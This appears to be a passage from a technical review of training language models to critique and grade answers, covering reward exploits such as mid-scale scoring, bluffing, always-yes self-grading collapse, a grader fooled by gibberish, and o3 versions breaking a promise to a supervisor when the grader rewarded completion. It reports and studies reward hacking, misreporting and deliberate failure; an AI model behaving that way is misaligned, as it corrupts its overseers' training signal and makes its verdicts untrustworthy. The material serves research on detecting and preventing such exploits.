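The exploits so far involve a verdict of right or wrong. V1-PairRL, the training method in *V1*, has a model score two solutions to a programming problem side by side, which allows a further exploit. The model first writes several programs, and each earns 1 if it passes all the tests and 0 otherwise. It then reads two of them and gives each a score from 1 to 10, which the software rescales to between 0 and 1. If solution $i$ gets a score of $v_i$ and its true value is $y_i$, the reward for judging the pair is

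$$r_{\text{verif}} = \frac12 \sum_{i \in \{A,B\}} \mathbb{1}\big[|v_i-y_i| \le 0.2\big]\,\big(1-|v_i-y_i|\big).$$

Under the bracketed condition, a score earns no reward unless it is within 0.2 of the truth. The researchers added this condition because the model otherwise learned to give every solution a safe score near the middle.

The table shows the reward for a pair with one right and one wrong solution.

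| Score for the right solution | Score for the wrong solution | Reward without the condition | Reward with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

*V1* explains the middle score as a way to avoid being very wrong. That can't be the whole explanation, because training maximises the average reward, and without the condition a score of 0.5 never earns more on average than the better of 0 and 1. If a solution has a 70% chance of being right, a score of 1 earns 0.7 on average and a score of 0.5 earns 0.5. But when the model can't tell right from wrong and half the solutions are right, every score earns 0.5 on average, so training doesn't move the model away from the middle. With the condition, a middle score earns nothing, so the model has to give scores closer to 0 or 1 to earn any reward.

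A drawback of this condition is that scores of 0.7 and 0.3 earn nothing even though they rank the two solutions correctly. The model learns to give scores that express certainty, which matters little if the scores only rank solutions but a lot if someone uses them as probabilities. Scores bunched around the middle are easy to spot in a histogram. After adding the condition, a designer should also check for scores bunched at the extremes regardless of whether the solutions are correct.

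#### The empty-solution loop

The second exploit in *V1* involves pairs in which both solutions are wrong. The model may start to write empty or trivially wrong programs, which it can easily recognise as wrong, so the judging reward stays high while the programs get worse. To prevent this, the researchers trained the model to judge only pairs with at least one correct solution.

*V1* describes this loop but doesn't measure it. Its ablation for the training method compares pairs of the model's current solutions with pairs prepared in advance, without removing the pairing rule. The evidence for the middle-score collapse is slightly better, since an appendix reports that, in a version that judges one solution at a time, removing the condition on the scores made the model much worse at writing programs.

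It is also unclear how the loop would arise. In V1-PairRL, the programs and the judgements are separate rollouts with separate rewards. The judging reward applies only to the judgement's tokens, and an empty program earns 0 from the tests, like any other failure. So the model gets no direct reward for writing programs that are easy to judge, as it would if the two rewards were summed.

Because the model uses the same parameters to write programs and judge them, a flawed judging reward can harm the programs even when it is never applied to their tokens, as the appendix shows. Chen and colleagues found further evidence that critique training can change answers. After training on critiques alone, their 7B model's solutions averaged 1,152 tokens, compared with 4,458 after training on answers alone, at nearly the same accuracy. On problems where every program fails, the answer reward gives every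 rollout an advantage of zero, so it doesn't correct these side effects.

However, shared parameters can make the programs emptier without giving the model an incentive to write them that way. With separate rollouts, the judging reward treats the programs as fixed, so it doesn't reinforce a change in them for making judging easier. The loop is therefore better understood as possible drift than as a strategy that training selects.

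The version that judges single solutions is evidence against a strong effect. It had to judge wrong programs on their own, which should also have given it an incentive to write empty ones. But on CodeContests, a set of competition problems, it was only about 6 points less accurate than V1-PairRL, which beat ordinary training by 8.7 points. So it seems to have improved on ordinary training, although the researchers may have left out problems on which every program failed.

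Because the pairing rule puts a right solution in every pair, a model that scores both solutions as right earns at least 0.5, and earns 1 when both are right. Using only pairs with one right and one wrong solution would limit the reward for always scoring both as right to 0.5. The rule also gives the model no practice on problems it always fails. This does little harm if the model only has to pick the better of two programs, but it prepares the model poorly for deciding whether to withhold both.

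#### Results at equal compute

In the equal-compute comparison described earlier, V1-PairRL used half of its eight rollouts per problem to judge pairs, while ordinary training used all eight to write programs. The table shows how many percentage points V1-PairRL gained over two alternatives. The first column compares single attempts. In the second column, each model wrote 16 programs and chose one by its own judgements, with V1-PairRL making 32 comparisons per problem.

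| Test set | Gain over ordinary training, one attempt | Gain over judging single solutions, best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 2.9 | 6.5 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 2.7 | 6.8 |
| CodeContests | 8.7 | 7.3 |

Judging pairs took more model calls than scoring the 16 programs once each, so the second column overstates the advantage for the same number of calls. The first column is the fairer comparison. It shows that half the rollouts can go to judging without making the programs worse, at least with both safeguards in place, but not how much either safeguard contributed.

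A designer can check for the loop by plotting the critique reward alongside answer length and the share of answers that pass the tests. If the critique reward rises while the other two fall, the critic is probably getting answers that are easier to critique.

### Bluffing where no check is possible

A critic can also earn reward by making a claim that the checker can't refute. Tests can prove that a program has a bug but not that it has none. A critic that earns reward for the verdict "correct" whenever the tests find no fault therefore also earns it for approving programs whose bugs the tests miss.

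Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied when this teaches a model to bluff. The model read a Python function and answered either "correct", which always earned a reward of $b$, or "buggy", with an input meant to expose the bug. Answering "buggy" earned $r$ if the input worked and nothing otherwise, so the model gained nothing by inventing a bug. When the function was buggy, the model could bluff by answering "correct" and be sure of $b$, while an honest attempt to expose the bug would earn $r$ only with some probability $p$.

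Suppose that $k$ of the $n$ rollouts for a buggy program bluff and the others attempt to expose the bug. If the advantage is the reward minus the group's mean, the average advantages are

$$A_{\text{bluff}} = \frac{n-k}{n}(b-pr), \qquad A_{\text{attempt}} = \frac{k}{n}(pr-b).$$

Let $p$ be the chance that an attempt finds a valid input, $r$ the reward for a valid input, and $b$ the reward for an unchecked "correct". Training favours honest attempts when $pr/b$ is above 1 and bluffs when it is below 1. Before training, one of the code models found a valid input in 73.5% of its attempts. If the reward for a valid input is 1, the reward for an unchecked "correct" has to be less than 0.735 for training to favour honest attempts.

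The same comparison explains why DeepSeekMath-V2's verifier can earn more reward by passing a proof with a minor error when it is unlikely to identify that error.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested the threshold in seven settings with models of 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. Besides code, they used logic puzzles about whether a statement follows from given facts and rules, and school mathematics problems on which the model could say "I don't know". In mathematics, giving up was the equivalent of bluffing. No run with a starting ratio above 1 ended in collapse, which they defined as at most 20% honest verdicts where bluffing was possible. Most of the limits they measured rest on one or two runs, and for code they could only place the threshold between 0.95 and 2.

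#### A race during training

Some runs survived below the threshold because the model's honest attempts improved. To test this explanation, Bottman and Oblomkov compared the checker with a lottery that randomly rewarded honest attempts at the starting model's success rate. Both gave the same average reward at first, but only the checker's increased as the attempts got better.

On the easier logic puzzles, with a starting ratio of 0.95, the share of honest verdicts fell to between 6% and 48% in all four runs with the checker, then recovered to between 68% and 85%. The success rate in these runs had risen from 0.77 to about 0.87, which raised the ratio above 1. Every run with the lottery collapsed. The outcome depends on whether the attempts become good enough before bluffs replace them.

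The same comparison applies to failing on purpose, since admitting a failure also earns a guaranteed reward instead of an uncertain one. A model that starts failing deliberately early in training might recover if its remaining real attempts improve quickly. But once it stops making real attempts on a problem, it has no successes to learn from.

#### Why a higher payment isn't always better

With a ratio just above 1, the model can still bluff for a long time. The training set also contains correct programs, and learning to approve those makes the model more likely to approve buggy ones, because the same parameters produce both verdicts. Bottman and Oblomkov estimate that on code the ratio has to be about 2.1 for honesty to improve from the first step.

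At a ratio of 1.25, one model called only 26% of buggy programs buggy after ten steps. When the researchers left correct programs out of training, the figure was 92%. But by step 30, the model trained without them also called every correct program buggy, although it had approved 80% of them before training. It had learned to give the same verdict on every program instead of passing off buggy ones as correct.

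Rewarding a model too heavily for exposing bugs has a similar effect. At a ratio of 2, the two code models approved 79% and 78% of correct programs after 100 training steps, about as many as before training. At a ratio of 3, they approved only 45% and 52%. A designer therefore has to measure verdicts on correct and buggy programs separately, because a rising share of bugs reported can mean either that the model is judging programs better or that it is rejecting more programs whether or not they have bugs.

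The sign of bluffing is that the model approves a growing share of programs with known bugs. It may still be able to recognise the bugs. In the logic puzzles, Bottman and Oblomkov trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activations before reinforcement learning and applied it unchanged to ten collapsed models. Given one random puzzle whose statement followed and one whose statement didn't, the classifier ranked the two correctly 92% to 99% of the time. The models' activations therefore still contained the information needed to judge the puzzles, although their verdicts no longer reflected it.

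#### Paying generously first

Because of this race, it may help to start with a large reward for honest attempts and reduce it after the success rate has risen. On the harder logic puzzles, Bottman and Oblomkov first rewarded a model only for answers with a valid proof, which raised its success rate from 0.66 to 0.77. They then switched to a reward that would have given the original model a ratio of 0.92 but gave the improved one 1.07. In three runs, honest verdicts never fell below 67% and ended at 78–82%. When the original model trained with the second reward from the start, honest verdicts fell to 4–15% and recovered only to 20–47%.

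For a critic that has to find bugs, a designer can measure how often its counterexamples work, set the reward so that the ratio is well above 1, and lower the reward only when a higher success rate keeps the ratio there. The upper limit depends on the model and the task. It was about 2.2 for both code models but near 4 for the easier logic puzzles, so the share of correct programs that the critic still approves is a better guide than a fixed number. These thresholds assume that the advantage isn't divided by the group's standard deviation. Bottman and Oblomkov calculate that with this division, which standard GRPO uses, the threshold for the easier puzzles would move to the point where $r$ equals $b$.

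## When the grader is a model, or the model itself

A program can confirm that a test fails, but it can't fully check an essay, a summary or a response to a complicated request. A model has to grade these instead, either a separate model or the one being trained. A model that always writes "correct" about its own answers is rewarded only as often as they are right if an accurate checker sets the reward. But if the model's own verdict sets the reward for its answer, it can get the full reward every time by writing "correct".

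### Checklists in place of a checker

*Soft-SVeRL* studies requests with several requirements, such as a request for three bullet points about Paris that avoid the word "travel". Before training, a language model turns each request into a checklist of usually five to eight yes-or-no questions. A grader answers each question about a response, and the reward depends on the share of yes answers. In the simplest version, a response that meets two of three requirements earns 2/3.

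Averaging a grader's judgements on $K$ questions reduces random error. If its mistakes are independent, the variance of the average is at most $1/(4K)$, compared with up to $1/4$ for one overall judgement. But averaging doesn't correct a grader that is too lenient on every question, and partial credit rewards incomplete responses.

The researchers trained a 7B model and tested it on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts whose requirements a program can check. The training reward did not use this program. The model scored 73.9% before training and 84.2% after 500 steps with a separate 20B grader and checklists. When the same grader gave one overall judgement per response instead, the model reached 80.8%. With a 120B grader, checklists gave 85.0% and overall judgements 85.6%, so checklists seem to help mainly when the grader is weak. The quality of the checklists also matters. After 200 steps with the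 20B grader, the model scored 82.4% with checklists written by DeepSeek-R1 but 75.1% with checklists written by the starting model.

### Always-yes collapse

The researchers then had the model grade its own responses, using the same parameters for both roles and its own verdicts as the reward. Its IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% by step 400. They call this *always-yes collapse* because the model comes to answer yes to almost every question, so poor responses earn high rewards.

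The paper gives two causes for a model grading its own responses too highly. The model tends to overrate the responses it finds easiest to write, because the same parameters determine both how it writes and how it grades. Training can also raise the reward by making the verdicts more lenient instead of making the responses better.

A model that grades its own answers can raise its reward faster by grading leniently than by answering better. Suppose it earns a reward of 1 for each answer it approves, solves half its equations, and approves 90% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Its average reward is 0.65. Solving 60% of the equations would raise this to 0.70, but approving 60% of its wrong answers while still solving only half the equations would raise it to 0.75.

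The gradient shows where the incentive comes from. If $r_\theta(x,y)$ is the probability that the model approves answer $y$ to problem $x$, the gradient of the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}_y\big[r_\theta(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_y\big[\nabla_\theta r_\theta(x,y)\big].$$

The left-hand term makes approved answers more likely, while the right-hand term makes the model more likely to approve any answer. A designer can remove the right-hand term by masking the verdict's tokens from the answer's reward. Training on the answers could still make the verdicts more lenient, because both depend on the same parameters, and the model would still overrate the kinds of answer it favours.

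The experiments don't isolate the effect of such a mask, but one run used a frozen copy of the starting model as the grader, which can't become more lenient during training. After 200 steps the trained model scored 73.8%, so it had neither collapsed nor improved. Preventing collapse is therefore not enough if the grader is too weak to improve the model.

### What the stabilisers recover

The method combines several measures to make self-grading work. The model votes on each checklist question several times. It also trains as a grader on examples with true labels and on its own recent responses, which it labels itself when its votes are clear enough. A penalty discourages yes votes on responses that fail at least one question. The table shows the results after 100 steps.

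| Version | IFEval score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 73.9% |
| True labels, three votes, strong penalty | 74.8% |
| True labels, three votes, weak penalty | 75.6% |
| True labels and self-labelled responses, three votes | 76.3% |
| True labels and self-labelled responses, eight votes | 77.0% |

The best version gained 3.1 points, while training with a separate 20B grader gained about ten in longer runs. The shorter runs stopped at step 100, so they don't show whether the stabilisers would have prevented collapse by step 400.

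The true labels are probably the essential part. If the model approved every response, every response would pass its whole checklist, and the penalty would never apply. The model would also label all its own responses as good. Only the examples with true labels would still train it to reject any.

### LaSeR

A model can learn to score itself without setting its own standard if a checker supplies the target. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LaSeR*, read the score from the probability that the model gives to one reserved token, $z$, immediately after its answer:

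$$r_s = \beta_v\big(\log \pi_\theta(z \mid x,y) - c\big).$$

For their 7B models, $\beta_v$ is 0.1 and $c$ is −23, the average log-probability of this token before training. A score of 1 therefore corresponds to a log-probability of −13, or a probability of about two in a million. The token stays so unlikely that training the score should hardly disturb the model's writing. A score above 0.5 counts as approval.

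Training reduces the squared difference between this score and the checker's result, with equal total weight for right and wrong answers. Approving a wrong answer now increases the loss.

The next table compares LaSeR with ordinary GRPO on mathematics problems. The verdict score is the harmonic mean of the model's accuracy in judging right answers and its accuracy in judging wrong ones, so a model that always gives the same verdict scores zero.

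| Starting model | Answers: GRPO | Answers: LaSeR | Verdicts: GRPO | Verdicts: LaSeR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OctoThinker 3B | 30.8% | 32.8% | 51.0 | 72.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.8% | 42.7% | 49.2 | 79.6 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B | 45.0% | 45.5% | 38.8 | 77.6 |

The GRPO models gave their verdicts on a prompt they had not trained on, so some of the gap may come from the format, as with RISE. A comparison with separate graders avoids this problem. On the Qwen model's answers, LaSeR's self-score was about as accurate as a 72B reward model (79.6 versus 80.0).

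After a warm-up, the self-score also made up a tenth of the answer's advantage. This is a mild form of the arrangement that collapsed in *Soft-SVeRL*, but here the checker supplied the other nine tenths and continued to correct the score. Leaving the self-score out of the advantage lowered answer accuracy by only 0.1 to 1.6 points.

LaSeR did worse without a rule-based checker. For general reasoning questions, Yang and colleagues used a 1.5B model to grade each answer against a reference. The verdict score during training was only 65 to 70, and including the self-score in the reward made the answers worse. They suspect that the grader's errors and the model's weaker general reasoning both contributed.

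### A trained grader that accepted gibberish

A separate grader with fixed parameters can't grow more lenient during training, but the model being trained can still find the grader's mistakes. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) studied graders that compare mathematics answers with a reference. Rule-based graders rejected 14% of correct answers on average because of differences in form, so the paper's combined system used a model to recheck every answer the rules rejected.

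With an untrained 1.5B grader, a 7B model's average accuracy rose to 57.3%, compared with 55.0% with the rules alone. Fine-tuning the grader on examples of grading improved its judgments. Among answers that the rules had rejected, it recognised 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and a larger share of its approvals were right.

After about 450 training steps with this better grader, the reward suddenly rose while the answers got worse. The model had learned to submit a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or long gibberish, and the grader accepted both. The model's best accuracy before the collapse was 55.6%. The researchers detected the exploit by sampling answers to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint and comparing the reward with labels from GPT-4o. Those labels had agreed closely with human judgements in a separate test on 1,000 examples.

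Huang and colleagues then tested a range of graders on 13 kinds of fake answer. Fine-tuning had raised the success rate of misleading opening phrases against their own grader from 21.7% to 35.0%. The 1.5B grader from the LaSeR experiment accepted gibberish in 18.1% of cases. Larger graders tended to be harder to fool, but not always. A general 72B model almost never accepted the fake answers, while a 72B model specialised in mathematics accepted 37.8% of wrong answers that came with a certain kind of explanation.

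The untrained 1.5B grader also failed many of these tests, accepting empty symbols 23.6% of the time, but the model in training never exploited it. A stronger model or a longer run might have, so a training run without exploitation doesn't show that a grader is safe.

Graders that output a verdict without writing any reasoning were much harder to fool. When the researchers trained a model with such a 3B grader, its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training. They suggest that written reasoning gives a misleading answer more opportunity to influence the verdict. Graders like this may be harder to use for written critiques, because checking whether a stated fault is real usually takes some reasoning. They also had a reference answer to compare with, which a grader of critiques may lack.

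### How reward can rise while correctness falls

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) gives a simple rule for how many errors a grader can make before training goes wrong. Training drives out wrong answers if the grader accepts a larger share of right answers than of wrong ones, and wrong answers take over if the reverse is true. A preregistered experiment on lenient test suites, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), also found that wrong answers don't multiply on average when the grader accepts right answers at a higher rate. But in one run, close to half of the reward that leaked through the weak tests went to programs with real bugs.

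Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, show why a good average isn't enough. They consider a grader that accepts every right answer and some wrong ones. If it accepts a share $p$ of all answers, and a share $q$ of the accepted answers are wrong, the share of right answers is $p(1-q)$. This changes over time at the rate

$$(1-q)\,\dot p - p\,\dot q,$$

where the dots mark rates of change. Training raises $p$, but if $q$ rises fast enough, correctness falls. For example, if acceptance goes from 60% to 70% while the share of errors among accepted answers goes from 10% to 30%, correctness drops from 54% to 49%.

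Training can increase the share of errors in two ways. Wrong answers that the grader accepts contribute to the update in proportion to how common they are, so once they are common they tend to become more common still. An update that favours right answers over rejected ones can also happen to favour accepted wrong answers even more, because all these answers depend on the same parameters.

In one experiment, a 0.5B model had to solve a puzzle by replacing six digits with pairs of digits. The grader checked only the last pair. Each prompt included a hint with the right last pair and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint always earned the reward. Over 20 rounds of GRPO, the share of answers the grader accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%.

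This result contradicts the simple rule. The grader accepted every right answer, so the difference between its acceptance rates for right and wrong answers stayed positive. That difference fell from about 0.44 at the start, when the grader accepted 56% of wrong answers, to about 0.01 at the end, when it accepted 99%. The grader hadn't changed, but the model had moved towards the kind of wrong answer that the grader always accepted. Error rates measured before training can therefore become useless during training.

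Moya and colleagues also prove that the training record alone can't reveal the problem, because the prompts, answers, rewards and updates would be the same whether the accepted answers were right or wrong. So no monitor that uses only this record is guaranteed to find the errors, and no correction based only on it is guaranteed to reduce them without also reducing right answers. Outside knowledge about the task or true labels for some of the accepted answers can help.

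### A critique that learns to predict the grader

If a critique earns a point when its verdict agrees with the grader's, the model earns the most by giving the verdict the grader is more likely to give, whether or not it is true. Suppose a grader accepts the wrong answer x = −1 whenever the solution ends with "I have checked this by substitution". The critique "this solution is correct" then earns the point, and "step 3 is wrong" earns nothing. The model therefore loses reward when its critique could have exposed the grader's mistake.

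A grader's random mistakes do less harm than mistakes that follow a recognisable pattern, because the model can learn the pattern. If a grader is wrong 20% of the time regardless of what the answer says, a true verdict still earns 0.8 on average and a false one 0.2, so honesty still earns more reward, though the model needs more data to learn to be honest.

Stated confidence is more sensitive to the grader's mistakes. Under a Brier penalty, a model scores best by stating the probability that the grader will accept its answer. With the same random mistakes, a model that is certain its answer is wrong would score best by stating a confidence of 0.2.

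A critique can agree with the grader almost every time and still usually be wrong. In the digit puzzle, a critique that approved every answer at the end of training would have agreed with the grader 99.4% of the time and been right 2.2% of the time. A mask wouldn't help either, because it doesn't make the reward more accurate.

#### Evidence from o3

A model could learn a grader's habits the way it learns other patterns, without any notion of a grader. It could also learn to work out what the grader will reward and act on that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for this second behavior in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run that targeted capabilities and included no safety training.

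They fine-tuned two copies of each version on invented documents with opposite claims. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other set reversed these preferences. The model then had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish a programming task.

| Version of o3 | Promise broken: grader rewards completion | Promise broken: grader rewards honesty | Difference |
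|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version had broken the promise about as often before it read any documents, so the 87% doesn't mean the documents made it dishonest. The 9% is striking because the late version kept its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, but mostly broke it when only the leadership wanted honesty.

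The pattern also appeared with harmless choices of coding style. Across 14 sets of tasks, the model increasingly followed the grader's preference over those of users, leadership or the law. Its choices changed little when the other parties' preferences conflicted with each other. The increase was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others. The researchers can't fully rule out that some difference between the documents favoured the grader.

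Training a model to exploit its rewards had a similar effect. Swapping the grader's preference changed the choice of coding style by 33 percentage points on average for the open model gpt-oss-120b, and by 86 points for a version trained this way. For a second model, Kimi K2.5, the change rose from 2 points to 15.

None of these experiments rewarded a critique, but they suggest that a model trained heavily with reinforcement learning may write the critique it expects the grader to score highly, even when it knows that its developers want an accurate one.

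### Which safeguards need true labels

Some safeguards need no true labels during training, but none of them can show that the grader is right. The table lists the main options from these studies.

| Safeguard | True labels needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the grader | None | The model can still exploit its mistakes |
| Take several votes | None | All the votes can share the same bias |
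| Penalise yes votes on failed responses | None | No effect once the model approves everything |
| Use a grader that outputs only a verdict | None during the run, but its own training needs labels | Tested with reference answers, not critiques |
| Train the self-grader on labelled examples | Yes, though *Soft-SVeRL* gives no number | Tested for only 100 steps |
| Fit the self-score to a checker | A reference answer for every training problem | Worked less well with a model as grader |
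| Audit accepted answers | About 72 to 293 per run in the digit puzzle | Tested on one simple kind of error |

For the audits in the last row, Moya and colleagues got true labels for a random sample of accepted answers. They used these labels to lower the probability of accepted errors, with an adjustment to avoid slowing the rise in acceptance. Correctness reached 97.2% when they audited every accepted answer (about 293 per run) and 95.2% when they audited a quarter (about 72). A version without the adjustment ended slightly higher, at 98.4% and 96.1%, so the labels mattered more than the exact method.

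A small number of labels was enough because more than half of the accepted answers were wrong at the start. Detecting rarer errors takes many more labels. For a 95% chance of including at least one wrong answer, a random sample of accepted answers has to contain 59 if 5% are wrong and 299 if 1% are wrong. Automatic labels like those in DeepSeekMath-V2 can't replace such an audit, because they miss any error the verifier always misses.

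The labels also have to come from the model's current answers. In the experiment with the fine-tuned grader, an audit at step 300 would probably have found nothing wrong, but the exploit took over about 150 steps later.

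## Testing whether the training worked

A rising reward is weak evidence that the critiques have become useful, because a model can raise the reward by approving everything, writing worse answers or exploiting the grader. A proper test uses new problems with reliable labels. The order of the steps below matters because each result affects how to interpret the next.

1. Measure answer accuracy and compare it with that of a model trained only on answers.
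2. Count how many outputs contain a readable verdict.
3. Measure the verdicts on right answers and on wrong answers separately.
4. Check whether the faults named in the critiques are real.
5. Remove one part of the training scheme at a time to find out what caused the result.

### Acceptance and detection

The *acceptance rate* $a$ is the share of right answers that the critique approves, and the *detection rate* $d$ is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. If a share $p$ of the answers are right, overall verdict accuracy is

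$$p\,a + (1-p)\,d.$$

A critic that approves everything has $a = 1$ and $d = 0$, so its verdict accuracy is simply the model's answer accuracy.

Two common measures combine the rates into one number. *Balanced accuracy* is their ordinary average. In papers on critiques, *F1* is often their harmonic mean, $2ad/(a+d)$, although elsewhere it usually combines a different pair of rates. A critic that always gives the same verdict has a balanced accuracy of 50% and an F1 of 0. A critic that tosses a coin gets 50% on both. F1 can therefore rank a coin toss above a critic that accepts 95% of right answers and detects 20% of wrong ones, whose F1 is 33%. Balanced accuracy ranks that critic higher, at 57.5%. Reporting both rates is safest.

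Neither measure shows how much a reader gains by trusting the verdicts. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring this with *verifier gain*, the accuracy of the approved answers minus the accuracy of all answers. Verifier gain predicted how much accuracy improved when a model kept answering until the critic approved. Across the 21 models tested, better problem solvers also gave more accurate verdicts, but they approved more of their own wrong answers and gained no more from checking themselves.

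The detection rate also depends on which model wrote the answers. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had a 72B model judge mathematics solutions by other models. It caught 68% of the wrong solutions by an 8B Llama model but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models often contradict themselves, while strong ones tend to build a consistent argument on an early mistake. A critic's detection rate can therefore fall during training just because the answers have improved. To separate changes in the critic from changes in the answers, a designer can test the critic on both the model's current answers and a fixed set of answers.

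The acceptance rate depends more on problem difficulty. Critics often solve a problem themselves and compare answers, so they reject right answers when their own solution is wrong. Zhou and colleagues found such mistakes in 39.1% of false rejections on hard problems. They also tried to give each critic four right and four wrong answers to every problem, which keeps easy problems from supplying most of the right answers and hard problems from supplying most of the wrong ones.

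### The results of Stepwise Think-Critique

*Stepwise Think-Critique* reports acceptance, detection and F1 for three versions of its 1.5B model. The table gives averages over five sets of mathematics problems, in percent. Balanced accuracy is calculated from the acceptance and detection rates, and the last two columns come from the paper's counts of verdicts.

| Training | Acceptance | Detection | F1 | Balanced accuracy | Verdict accuracy | Verdict accuracy if it approved everything |
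|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on examples | 98.8 | 11.4 | 20.0 | 55.1 | 73.3 | 71.4 |
| Then reinforcement learning without a critique reward | 95.7 | 21.2 | 34.3 | 58.5 | 65.4 | 59.6 |
| Then reinforcement learning with a critique reward | 89.8 | 42.6 | 56.1 | 66.2 | 71.2 | 61.5 |

The fine-tuned model has the highest overall verdict accuracy, even though it approves nearly every answer. The critique reward doubled the detection rate and lowered acceptance by about six points. This is a real improvement, but 57.4% of the wrong answers still pass.

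The reward raised F1 by almost 22 points and balanced accuracy by about eight. F1 rose more because it also increases when the two rates are closer together, which a model can achieve just by rejecting more answers. The paper notes that the share of answers rejected rose to 21% and compares this with the 29% it says were actually wrong. However, by its counts 38.5% of answers were wrong, and the 29% matches the share of verdicts that were wrong.

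The paper calculates F1 for each set of problems, then averages the scores, which range from 35.2% on Minerva to 69.6% on AIME 2024. On Minerva, 34% of the answers the critic approved were right, compared with 31% of all answers, so its approval provided almost no information. On AIME, the figures were 71% and 54%. But only 58 wrong AIME answers had a readable verdict, so the 60.3% detection rate has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. The true margin is probably wider, because the 58 answers include repeated attempts at the same problems.

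All these figures exclude the unreadable outputs described earlier. Without the critique reward, 80.9% of outputs had a readable verdict, close to the share with the reward, so comparing the two versions trained by reinforcement learning is still fair. The fine-tuned version had a much lower share, which makes it harder to compare with them. Zhou and colleagues count an unreadable verdict as half right, which limits how much a model can gain by failing to finish difficult critiques.

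The model solved 41.2% of the problems before any of this training, 39.1% after fine-tuning and 48.4% after the full scheme. The paper gives no answer accuracy for the version without a critique reward, so the improvement could have come entirely from the answer reward.

Small test sets make accuracy scores noisy. When the researchers repeated the AIME test of the finished model 16 times, with eight attempts per problem each time, accuracy had a standard deviation of two points. A three-point difference between two models on this test could therefore easily be chance. The researchers also trained each version only once, so differences between training runs add uncertainty.

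### Checking the reasons

A critic can reject a wrong answer for a false reason, so the test should also cover the critique's content. *Stepwise Think-Critique* used GPT-5-mini to label every step in 240 solutions from each set of problems, then compared the model's verdict on each step with these labels. Adding the critique reward raised the share of wrong steps the model detected from 31.6% to 57.3%, but lowered the share of right steps it accepted from 93.9% to 85.1%. F1 rose from 46.4% to 67.4%.

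The labels contain errors. GPT-5-mini's judgements of final answers agreed with the checker about 90% of the time. For the AIME solutions, the researchers had a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, label more than 60,000 steps. GPT-5-mini marked 19.2% of the steps as wrong, while Claude marked 10.1%. The reported agreement rates imply that Claude accepted more than half of the steps that GPT-5-mini had marked as wrong.

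The critic's F1 on AIME was nearly the same with either set of labels, at 71.0% and 71.4%. That supports the comparison between versions, but the labels differed more on how many of the steps the critic rejected were actually wrong, with 48% by GPT-5-mini's labels and only about 27% by Claude's. Only careful human labels could show which figure is closer to the truth. Agreement between two models is limited evidence because they can share mistakes. The model also learned to write critiques from examples by GPT-5, so GPT-5-mini, as a closely related judge, may favour the same standards.

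Another way to test the reasons is to see whether they help repair the answer. Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, separated the effect of the reasons from that of the verdict. They had an 8B model revise its solutions over 20 rounds and always gave it the true verdict. In the baseline, the only comment was that the solution appeared to be incorrect. Comments from an untrained critic raised final accuracy on hard problems by 5.2 points over the baseline, and comments from a trained critic added another 3.2.

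The critic learned both from a verdict reward and by imitating a copy of itself that could see a reference solution. Training on the verdict reward alone improved the revisions only slightly. This supports the earlier evidence that accurate verdicts don't guarantee useful reasons.

### The comparisons a fair test needs

To test whether a split reward works, a designer has to train several versions of the model on the same problems from the same starting point. In the table, $\hat A^a$ and $\hat A^c$ are the advantages from the answer's and the critique's rewards, each normalised separately. $\hat A^{a+c}$ is the advantage from their sum.

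| Version | Answer tokens | Critique tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Answer reward only | $\hat A^a$ | no critique |
| Summed reward | $\hat A^{a+c}$ | $\hat A^{a+c}$ |
| Separate rewards, no mask | $\hat A^a + \hat A^c$ | $\hat A^a + \hat A^c$ |
| Separate rewards with a mask | $\hat A^a$ | $\hat A^c$ |

The last two versions differ only in the mask, so comparing them measures its effect. Comparing the second and third measures the effect of normalising the rewards separately. Without the third version, a designer could credit the mask with an improvement that came from separate normalisation. DCPO's ablation is the closest published test of separation, but it used a stated confidence rather than a written critique.

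The version trained only on answers should use as much compute as the others, for example by using the critiques' share for extra answers. Wu and Raghunathan included such a control. They started with a model that had stopped improving under ordinary answer training, then trained it to revise its solutions using comments from a fixed critic. Its first-attempt accuracy on hard problems, without the critic's help, rose from 36.7% to 47.7%. Ordinary answer training with the same additional compute produced no gain, so extra training alone can't explain the improvement.

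Comparing results from different papers is less reliable. Pan and colleagues trained on one combined reward of 1 for a right answer with an accurate verdict, 0.5 for a right answer with a wrong verdict, and 0.25 for a wrong answer that the model rejects. At all three model sizes, their method had higher average answer and verdict accuracy than RISE, which rewards solutions and critiques separately. This shows that a combined reward can produce good results, but not that it is better than separate rewards, because the method also used a different training algorithm and regularly replaced the reference model that limits how far the trained model can drift. Without those replacements, the 3B model's verdict accuracy fell from 77.0% to 70.8%, below RISE's 74.3%.

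Pan and colleagues also report only overall verdict accuracy. On Minerva, all three of their models scored 17 to 20 points lower than they would have by rejecting every answer.

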